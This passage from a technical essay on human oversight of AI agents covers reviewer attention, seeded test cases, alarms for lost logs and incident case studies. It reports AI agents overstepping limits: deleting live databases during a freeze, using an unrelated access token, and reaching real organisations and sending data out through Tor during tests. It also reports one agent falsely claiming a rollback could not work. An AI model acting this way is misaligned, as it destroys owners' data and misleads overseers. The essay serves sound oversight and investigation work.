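or about 12%. A perfect path would raise it to 13.6%. The table shows the same calculation for a more attentive reviewer.

| Share of visible dangers the reviewer refuses | Stopped if 90% of details arrive | Stopped if all arrive | Gain from a perfect path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 12.2% | 13.6% | 1.4 points |
| 89% (the classifier) | 80.1% | 89.0% | 8.9 points |

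An operator whose reviewers resemble Anthropic's testers would therefore gain little from repairing the path to deliver the last 10% of details. Doubling the reviewers' attention or blocking the worst actions outright would help far more. The same repair would help over six times as much if the reviewer were as good as the classifier. If only 20% of details arrived, repairing the path would be the first priority with either reviewer.

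The calculation assumes that a reviewer who doesn't see the detail always approves, but some will refuse out of general suspicion. If such reviewers refused 3% of the time, which is how often Claude Code users refuse prompts of all kinds, the total would rise from 12.2% to 12.5%. The formula also treats arrival and attention as independent, but a very long command could be cut off and also tire the reader.

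An operator can check the formula by sending harmless but dangerous-looking actions through the whole path without telling the reviewers about the test. If the reviewers stop far fewer of these actions than the two separate rates predict, the path and the reviewers are probably failing in the same cases.

### Why an 80-person study found more refusals

Reviewers did much better in Hossain and colleagues' study of four approval screens. Even with the conventional prompt, which often hid the danger, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions after two practice rounds, so they had little time to form a habit of approving. Half of the 12 requests were unsafe, and after a few the volunteers could have guessed that many were bad. Reviewing was also their only task, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get through coding work.

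*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants whose approval was required for every action refused those seven 59.7% of the time.

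| Study and screen | Decisions per person | Unsafe or unrequested | Share of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Varied, sometimes over 50 | 1 | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval for every action | 18 | 7 | 59.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 12 | 6 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 12 | 6 | 75.8% |

The table fits the idea that people catch more when bad requests are common, but too much else differs between the studies to prove it. In Yan's study, approval depended heavily on the action. Participants who reviewed every action by hand allowed the assistant to phone the airport 88% of the time and to announce the user's trip publicly 21% of the time. Another group saw only the ten actions that a model passed on to them, seven of which were unrequested. Although bad requests were much more common for this group, it refused a slightly smaller share of them,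 53.9%.

Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter either. A third group set its own rules in advance, mostly choosing to be asked each time. They faced 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan warns that the comparison isn't clean, because the actions people in this group saw depended on the rules they had set.

Research on visual search isolates the effect of rarity better, because the same people can search similar images with targets at different rates. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of images with targets from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage task increased the miss rate fourfold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people were much more inclined to answer "nothing there" when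 targets were rare (an effect size of 1.80, where 0.8 counts as large). Their ability to tell targets from other things barely changed. The smaller studies reported larger effects, so 1.80 may be an overestimate.

If approval works the same way, a reviewer who approves dangerous commands still has the ability to recognise them, but has come to expect that requests are safe. That would be encouraging, because expectations are easier to change than ability. But finding a knife in an X-ray image is a different task from understanding a shell command, and these experiments can't show how far the result applies to approving commands.

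### A trial that varies both

None of these studies varied both what the screen showed and how rare the dangers were, so they don't show whether a better screen still helps when almost every request is safe. A trial could test this by giving each person 100 requests, with 1, 7 or 50 of them dangerous. These counts rise about sevenfold at each step because Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found that detection follows the logarithm of how often a target appears. Evenly spaced rates, such as 10%, 30% and 50%, would miss most of the change.

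Half the people at each level would get a conventional prompt and half a fuller screen. Everyone would face the same dangerous request at the same position, say number 80, and the researchers would mainly measure the share who refused it. This separates the effect of rarity from that of fatigue, since all the groups would have made 79 decisions by then. The researchers would also count refusals of safe requests, because a group could refuse the dangerous request simply by refusing everything.

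Request 80 should come in two versions, one where the danger is visible on both screens and one where it depends on a fact that only the fuller screen shows. People who approve the first version have missed a danger shown on their screen. For the second version, comparing approvals between the two screens shows how much leaving out the fact affects people's decisions, and comparing the three levels shows whether supplying it still helps when dangers are rare.

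The main obstacle is the number of people needed. At the rarest level, each person supplies only one dangerous decision, so the researchers would need about 240 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 14% to 24%. With two screens, three levels and two versions, there would be 12 groups, or nearly 2,900 people. At the median speeds in Hossain and colleagues' study, each person would take between about half an hour and an hour. Dropping the middle level would require a third fewer people but wouldn't show how the results change between the two extremes.

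### Seeded threats in airport screening

Airports have used seeded cases for years. Their software, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then learns whether they caught it. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), a four-month study at one airport, about 2% of the images were seeded.

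*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed two years of results covering 1,482 screeners and 642,035 seeded images. Screeners working beside the security lane missed 13.07% of the images. They missed about 9% fewer in a quiet room away from the passengers, but took slightly longer. Their catch rate fell during a session, and fell faster when they had more bags to check per minute. These effects were small compared with the differences between individual screeners.

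Work rate seems to matter more than time alone. Buser and colleagues let some screeners work for up to 60 minutes instead of the usual 20, and their catch rate fell only when the load was high. They also describe an earlier airport study in which the catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30 when screeners viewed more than 5.4 images a minute. Operators who want to limit reviewers' workload should probably limit prompts per minute as well as hours.

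The screeners caught about 87% of rare threats and Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, so people can review carefully even when threats are rare. Screeners are trained, work short shifts, and do nothing but search images while at the machine. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who fall below a minimum score and test them before they return. A developer approving prompts in the middle of other work has none of this.

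The airport scores may also be too high, because screeners can learn to spot the fake images instead of the weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 seeded images. About 34% either had visible flaws, such as a gun that passed through the heel of a shoe, or showed a threat where no attacker would hide it. The figure was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. In contrast to the airport scores, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. Sending a person with a hidden weapon through a checkpoint also tests the equipment and the procedures, which a seeded image cannot do.

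An approval prompt could have similar flaws, such as a repository that doesn't exist or a folder name the team would never use. The safest way to make a seeded case is to take a real past request and change only the field needed to make it dangerous.

Seeding may also improve reviewers' performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find rare letters among similar ones, and mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. In one experiment this raised detection of the rare targets from 68.7% to 74.4%. Detection improved mostly for the letter that appeared most often in the extra trials, from 70.5% to 78.9%. The other letter's increase, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could have been chance. Reviewers who keep seeing seeded deletions might therefore get better at catching deletions but no better at noticing a push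 to a public repository.

Medical Xpress (2013) reported a similar result from a phone game about baggage screening, in which players found 27% of the rarest items but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. Half of the bags contained something to find, so the players didn't miss the rare items simply because they expected to find nothing.

Other remedies have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including a forced delay before people could answer, so holding back the approve button may not be enough. Seeding has a mixed record. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, it did not improve detection over having two people read each scan, and in an earlier experiment described in *Individual differences*, bursts of frequent targets produced more false alarms as well as more catches.

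Becker and colleagues recommend telling people immediately when they miss a seeded target. But Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made people even more inclined to answer "nothing there", probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. It seems best to give reviewers feedback on seeded cases but not to congratulate them on each safe approval.

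The airports' 2% seeding rate would be too low for some agent reviewers. In OpenAI's April snapshot, 3 of 10,000 actions reached a person. If 2% of the prompts a reviewer saw were seeded, one seeded case would appear for roughly every 167,000 actions. Reviewers who see few real prompts need a much higher share of seeded ones, or separate practice sessions.

### Checks that keep running

A test programme can lose its own data. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how the Transportation Security Administration used its screening tests. According to the news site HSToday, airports' results were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014 because software was incompatible and results weren't uploaded automatically. During those years, anyone who looked at the national figures saw only part of the results. GAO recommended that airports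 submit complete results, by hand if necessary, and the government has since carried out the recommendation.

The same can happen to an agent's records in normal operation, so some checks have to run continuously. The simplest is to number every event in a sandbox consecutively, which OpenShell's per-request numbers don't do, and have the receiving system raise an alarm if a number is missing. The enforcement layer should also send its latest number at regular intervals and when the sandbox closes, so that the receiving system can detect the loss of the most recent events.

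To catch other faults, software checks every hour that the events the proxy handled reached the reviewer's system, allowing a few minutes for late arrivals. It should compare identifiers as well as totals, because the totals still agree if the path loses one record and duplicates another. The proxy's total has to come from a counter inside the proxy, because an event that the queue dropped would be missing from both the log and the reviewer's system. For writes that the proxy allowed, the operator can also compare the log with GitHub's own history, which doesn't depend on OpenShell.

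Overseers need a separate alarm for missing events, because an empty screen can mean a broken connection as well as an idle agent. Agents often stop producing events for harmless reasons, such as waiting for a person, so if the alarm sounded every time events stopped, people would soon get annoyed and switch it off.

A regular tracer avoids this problem. If each sandbox sends one a minute, the alarm can sound after three in a row fail to arrive. Even if the path lost 1% of tracers at random, three in a row would be lost by chance only about once every two years in each sandbox. The tracers also keep the estimate of the loss rate current, because each sandbox sends 300 every five hours. At one an hour, sending 300 would take twelve and a half days.

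The alarm has to travel by a different route from the log, or a failed gateway will stop both. Someone should occasionally disconnect the path deliberately to confirm that the alarm sounds. The operator must decide beforehand what the agent does when the alarm goes off. Holding every action stops work whenever logging fails, so it may be enough to hold actions that are hard to undo and let the agent keep reading files.

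## Investigating an incident in which the overseer lacked context

Even when the reporting path is well tested, someone will eventually approve an action that does harm, and colleagues will be inclined to blame that person. An investigator has to establish whether the screen showed the danger at the time of approval, which can be hard a month later, when the sandbox no longer exists and the software has changed.

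### From the harm back to the missing detail

The first job is to save the evidence, and stopping the agent can destroy some of it. A playbook that the open project AI Investigations last revised in June 2026 recommends containing an agent in stages, first revoking its credentials, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and killing it only as the last stage. The agent's working memory is the first evidence to disappear. Its local files last until somebody deletes them. The model's supplier may delete its logs within 30 days, so AI Investigations advises asking the supplier on the first day to keep them. OpenShell's supervisor keeps at most three daily log files, so an investigator who starts on day five may find no record of the incident there.

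The investigation itself then has five steps.

1. Name the decision. Who could have prevented the harm, by doing what, and by when? If nobody had a decision to make, the fault lies in the permissions or the lack of a gate, and no screen could have helped.
2. Rebuild what the system knew at that moment, from records the agent could not write.
3. Rebuild what the person was shown, and when it appeared.
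4. Follow the missing detail along the path to the last stage that has it and the first that doesn't.
5. Ask whether the detail would have changed the decision.

Suppose that in April 2026 a developer approved a rule for GitHub in OpenShell, and an hour later curl deleted a repository. The decision to examine is the approval. The proposal stored in the gateway set no limit on methods or paths, so it allowed deletions. The developer's screen, in the version used at the time, showed `api.github.com:443` and the agent's assurance that curl would write one file, but not the lack of limits. That detail was therefore lost when the command-line tool turned the stored rule into text.

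Investigators need to compare timestamps carefully because the records come from machines whose clocks may differ. If the clock on the developer's laptop is three seconds slow, an approval can appear to come before its request. Even when the two records share a request ID, it doesn't always show which came first.

The agent's own explanation is weak evidence at any step, as it was in the OpenClaw inbox case.

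### Would the detail have changed the decision?

Nobody can rerun the incident, and anyone who knows how it ended will find the danger obvious, so it is better to ask people who don't know. The investigator could show the original screen to 40 developers and the same screen with the missing detail added to another 40, mixing the request in with ordinary ones.

Imagine that 90% of the first group approve and 25% of the second. At most 25 developers in 100 would approve both versions, so at least 65 would approve the original and refuse the fuller one. Among those who approve the original, the share who would have refused with the detail is therefore at least

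65 / 90 ≈ 72%

It can't be more than 75 / 90, or about 83%, because only 75 in 100 refuse the fuller version. If 85% of the second group had approved, the same calculation would give between 6% and 17%, so the missing detail would have been a poor explanation for the mistake.

These percentages were calculated as if the two groups' approval rates were exact, but with 40 people in each group, those rates would be rough estimates. The percentages also describe developers in general, and the developer who approved the rule may have been more careful or more tired than most.

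A model reviewer is easier to test. If the operator has kept the reviewer's exact input and the same model version, the investigator can add the missing field and rerun the decision a hundred times. Anthropic used a similar method on agents after the incidents described below, restarting them from chosen points in the transcript with altered evidence and checking whether their actions changed.

### Why the displayed view must be stored

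The software that displays event records changes, so an investigator needs more than a record and the current software to recover what somebody saw. An investigator who looked up the April proposal with OpenShell's current command would see `[L4]` after the address and might conclude that the developer had ignored a warning. But the developer never saw that label, because zredlined added it in May.

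What a reviewer saw also depends on things outside the record, such as whether they clicked to expand a folded command like those in Zed's dialog. A narrow window or an unopened link can also hide information from them.

The approval system should therefore save the following with each decision:

- the text as displayed, with the version of the software and the template;
- which parts were visible, and which links or folded sections the reviewer opened;
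- the times at which the prompt appeared and the reviewer answered;
- for actions that are hard to undo, an image of the screen.

The images take up little storage. A thousand a day at 200 kilobytes each come to about 73 gigabytes a year. Privacy is a more serious concern. A screen can contain customer data or a password, so the images need the same access limits and deletion dates as the full event records. The agent must not be able to alter the images.

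A saved screen shows what the overseer could have read, but not whether they read it. The time they took helps a little. Someone who approves a 40-line command after one second can't have read it, but a minute's delay doesn't prove that they did, because they may have been doing something else.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pressure rose in a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to release it. When the pressure fell, the valve failed to close and cooling water kept escaping. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent, according to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, but it made the valve appear shut. According to BTW Media, operators took about two hours and 22 minutes to stop the leak, which they did by closing another valve downstream.

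The information was lost before anything was recorded, because the plant had no indicator of the valve's actual position. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists this among the root causes and notes that a "command to close" is not an adequate proxy. Better control room displays could not have supplied the missing measurement.

The light was itself a fix, added after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, according to the President's Commission. A minimal pair would have exposed the flaw, because the light looks the same whether the command to close goes to a working valve or a stuck one. Similarly, "ALLOWED" in an OpenShell log means that the proxy let the request through, not that GitHub carried it out.

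The operators had other evidence of the leak: the drain pipe was hotter than normal, radiation was rising in the containment building, its sump was filling with water, and the pressure in the cooling system was falling. The commission found their training deficient and named it as another cause. A light wired to the valve itself would very probably have led them to stop the leak sooner, since they only had to close one other valve. But better-trained operators might have worked out the valve's position without such a light.

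In the same accident, the operators at first missed a warning that the control room did display. Two lights indicated that closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. According to the commission, a maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The operators took eight minutes to realise that the valves were closed. A record of the control panel's signals would not have shown that one light was hidden while the other was in plain view.

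### The August 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a power failure spread across eight US states and part of Canada and left 50 million people without electricity. The Register (2004) reported that the official investigation listed the silent failure of an alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, among the direct causes.

Control-room operators cannot watch every line and generator, so they rely on software that sounds an alarm when something changes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs how that software failed. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm process stalled while processing one event. New data piled up and overflowed its buffers, and from then on the operators received no alarms. The logging function failed too, so the operators had no list of missed alarms to consult.

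The rest of the system kept collecting valid data about the power lines and sending it to neighbouring companies, so for a while those companies knew more about the state of FirstEnergy's network than its own operators did.

| Time | What FirstEnergy's systems or staff knew | What reached the operators |
|---|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | Alarm software stops working | Nothing |
| 2:20 | Remote terminals begin to fail, and the computer pages an engineer | Nothing until 2:36, when a technician phones about one terminal |
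| 2:27 | A major line trips and reconnects | No alarm, but a neighbouring company phones about it at 2:32 |
| 2:41 | The main alarm server fails, and the computer pages an engineer | No word from the computer staff |
| 2:54 | The backup server fails, with another page | No word from the computer staff |
| 3:08 | Staff restart the main server and its checks pass | Still no alarms |

The computer staff knew that servers had failed but did not tell the control room. The alarm function was still frozen after the restart, but the staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. Their diagnostic test confirmed that the process was running but did not show whether the alarms were working.

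The operators' other displays were also misleading. Some paper charts kept scrolling with the pen stuck at the last valid reading, so a failed instrument appeared to show a steady value. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59.

The phone calls make this case especially useful to an investigator. Other companies told the operators that lines were in trouble, but the operators discounted the reports because they conflicted with the old information on their own screens. The missing alarms therefore left a gap in what the operators knew and also made correct warnings from elsewhere seem wrong.

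If the operators had known about the failure, they would probably have acted differently, though the blackout might still have happened. They could have warned their neighbours to watch the network more closely, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the body then responsible for North American grid standards. They could also have checked their own data by hand, but the task force thought they would have had difficulty finding the relevant screens quickly.

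NERC also partly blamed the operators, because more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the alarm system. That seems a little harsh, given that the system had no alarm for its own failure. After losing a generator that afternoon, the company had also not checked whether its network could survive another failure, and the regional coordinator's analysis software was not working properly.

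### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. One employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had data from the car's sensors, video of the operator, and a recording of everything on the tablet that connected her to the driving system. Together, these gave investigators an unusually complete record of both the car and the operator.

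The table combines the NTSB's timeline with its findings about the alerts and the operator's gaze.

| Seconds before impact | What the car had detected | What the car told the operator | Where she was looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | No alert | Down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately an unknown object and a vehicle, not in its path | No alert | Down |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in its path | No alert | Down |
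| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in its lane | No alert | Down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle directly in its path: an emergency | No alert | Down, until about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | The same, with a collision now unavoidable under its braking limits | A sound, as the car planned to slow down gradually | At the road |

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. This information was lost inside the system, before it could reach any display. The software did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the crash, so it could not have reported one earlier.

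When the car detected the emergency, it held back its braking for a second while it checked that the hazard was real. Uber had designed it to do this because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. The car did not alert the operator during that second, although she was supposed to be the main safeguard. The tablet displayed the route and the car's movement throughout.

We can use the recorded speeds and the police's figure for how hard the car could brake on that road (0.92 g) to estimate what earlier alerts would have achieved. If the car had sounded an alert 1.2 seconds before impact and the operator had braked fully one second later, she would have braked for 0.2 seconds and hit the woman at about 36 mph instead of 39, so the lack of that alert made very little difference.

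Volvo, which built the car, estimated in simulations with ideal sensors that its own collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, but the car switched that system off whenever Uber's was driving. If the operator had braked fully one second after such a warning, the car could have stopped about 20 feet short of the woman. If the operator had braked half a second later, the car would still have hit her, at roughly 12 mph.

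But it is unclear whether this operator would have reacted in a second. When an alert sounded 19 minutes before the crash, she took control after three seconds, which would have been too late in the emergency. That alert announced a routine handover, though, so her response to it is a poor guide to how she would have reacted to an emergency warning.

The operator's view of the road was also a better source of information than the tablet. The NTSB found that she had a clear view of the woman for the full 5.6 seconds, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but the recording contradicted this, and records from the video services showed that her phone had been streaming a television programme for the whole trip. Without the stored display, nobody could have ruled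 out a distracting message on Uber's own screen.

The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for removing the second employee from each car and for rarely checking video of its operators. The crash was mainly a failure of attention, but a system that relied on a person to handle emergencies should have alerted her to this one.

After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company saw no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

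### Replit and PocketOS

No official body has published a report on either of the best-known database deletions by coding agents, and the accounts come mainly from the customers.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted the live database during a freeze, when Lemkin had told it to change nothing. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent said a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

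These are two separate failures. Nobody asked Lemkin to approve the deletion, so he made no decision that a screen could have informed. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had the access needed to violate it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, which fixes the permissions.

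Lemkin lacked context during the recovery. Replit's platform could restore the data, but Lemkin had only the agent's account, which was false. We know the missing fact would have changed the decision because Lemkin restored the data after learning that this was possible. A recovery page listing the available backups would have supplied the fact without going through the agent.

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, an agent running in Cursor hit a credentials problem in a test environment, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held both the live data and the backups. Deleting it took one request, with no confirmation step.

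The overseer was never asked about the deletion, so this incident should not be classified as missing context, even though the agent guessed wrongly about what it was deleting. Either a token that could not delete volumes or a gate that held the request would have prevented the loss.

Somebody at PocketOS had earlier created the token to manage web domains, and Crane says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete data. If Crane is right, a person did approve broad access without seeing how broad it was, much like a developer using OpenShell's old display. To check Crane's account, an investigator would want to see the page where PocketOS created the token as it looked on that day.

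### The 2026 cyber-test incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered afterwards that AI agents had acted against real organisations during tests of the agents' hacking ability.

Anthropic's overseers believed that the tests had no internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and that Irregular, the company that built the tests, didn't know either. The transcripts contained evidence of the connection, but nobody was monitoring the logs in real time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that for most evaluations, Anthropic ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had finished.

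Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test. By 24 July Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. No alarm had brought them to light, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

The search was also incomplete, because the AI agent Anthropic had used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of them. Staff came across that set in August, while collecting material for an outside review by METR, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which a model then read. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. An investigator can guard against such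 omissions by comparing the collected transcripts with an independent list of every run.

In September, Anthropic also corrected part of its first account, published in July, which had explained the incidents largely by what the models believed about their surroundings, based on what they had written. In its alignment assessment of the incidents, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements. Monitoring has the same weakness. One type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed one of the four incidents, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

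AISI's overseers had deliberately given their agents internet access but did not know what the agents were doing with it. AISI's *Incident Report* dates the activity to between 25 and 28 July 2026. On the morning of the 28th, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found unsanctioned actions in 10.

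The speed of that response suggests the records were clear enough once somebody looked. AISI lacked a monitor built to watch the test as it ran, and it is now adding one. Anthropic has added a classifier that blocks attempts to probe or escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

In both sets of incidents, the detail stayed in the records because no step in the process brought it to anyone's attention. Neither involved a reviewer approving something on the basis of a poor screen. Anthropic does describe a failure by reviewers in its training work, where automated monitors flagged some faulty training tasks and human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms.

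Both organisations investigated themselves, although each has also asked METR for an independent review. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, including the agents' apparent motives. Those investigations should also cover what the overseers could see, which requires different evidence.

### The cases compared

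| Case | Detail missing | Stage of loss | Other causes | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Whether the relief valve had closed | Before any record: no instrument measured it | Poor training | Strong: a presidential commission |
| 2003 blackout | That the alarms had stopped | Between the data and the alarm display, then between computer staff and operators | No check on whether the network could survive another failure; faulty analysis software at the regional coordinator | Strong: an official task force with a timed record |
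| Tempe | That something was in the car's path | Inside the car's software, then a one-second delay before the alert | The operator was watching her phone; weak supervision by Uber | Very strong: sensor data, a recorded display and video of the operator |
| Replit, recovery | That a rollback would work | The agent's statement replaced a check | The agent could change live data during a freeze | Moderate: the customer's account, with the deletion confirmed by the company |
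| PocketOS, deletion | None that a reviewer needed, because nobody was asked | Does not apply | A token with too much power; no confirmation step; backups kept with the data | Limited: mainly the founder's account |
| Anthropic's tests | That the tests could reach the internet | Between the transcripts and any reader | A misconfiguration; reliance on a single safeguard | Fairly strong on how it came to light, but from the company itself |
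| AISI's tests | What the agents were doing online | Between the transcripts and any reader | Open internet access; some faulty task instructions | The same, from the institute itself |

Only the first four rows involve a person who made a decision without knowing an important fact, and in Tempe that person could have seen the danger through the windscreen. The blackout and Replit's recovery are the clearest examples of information that existed but didn't reach the person who needed it. At Three Mile Island the information did not exist, so the remedy was a new sensor rather than a better way to pass information on.

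In the last three rows, nobody was approving anything when the harm happened, so a clearer approval screen would have made no difference. PocketOS needed a token with fewer permissions, and the two testing organisations needed a way to monitor the runs and stop them.
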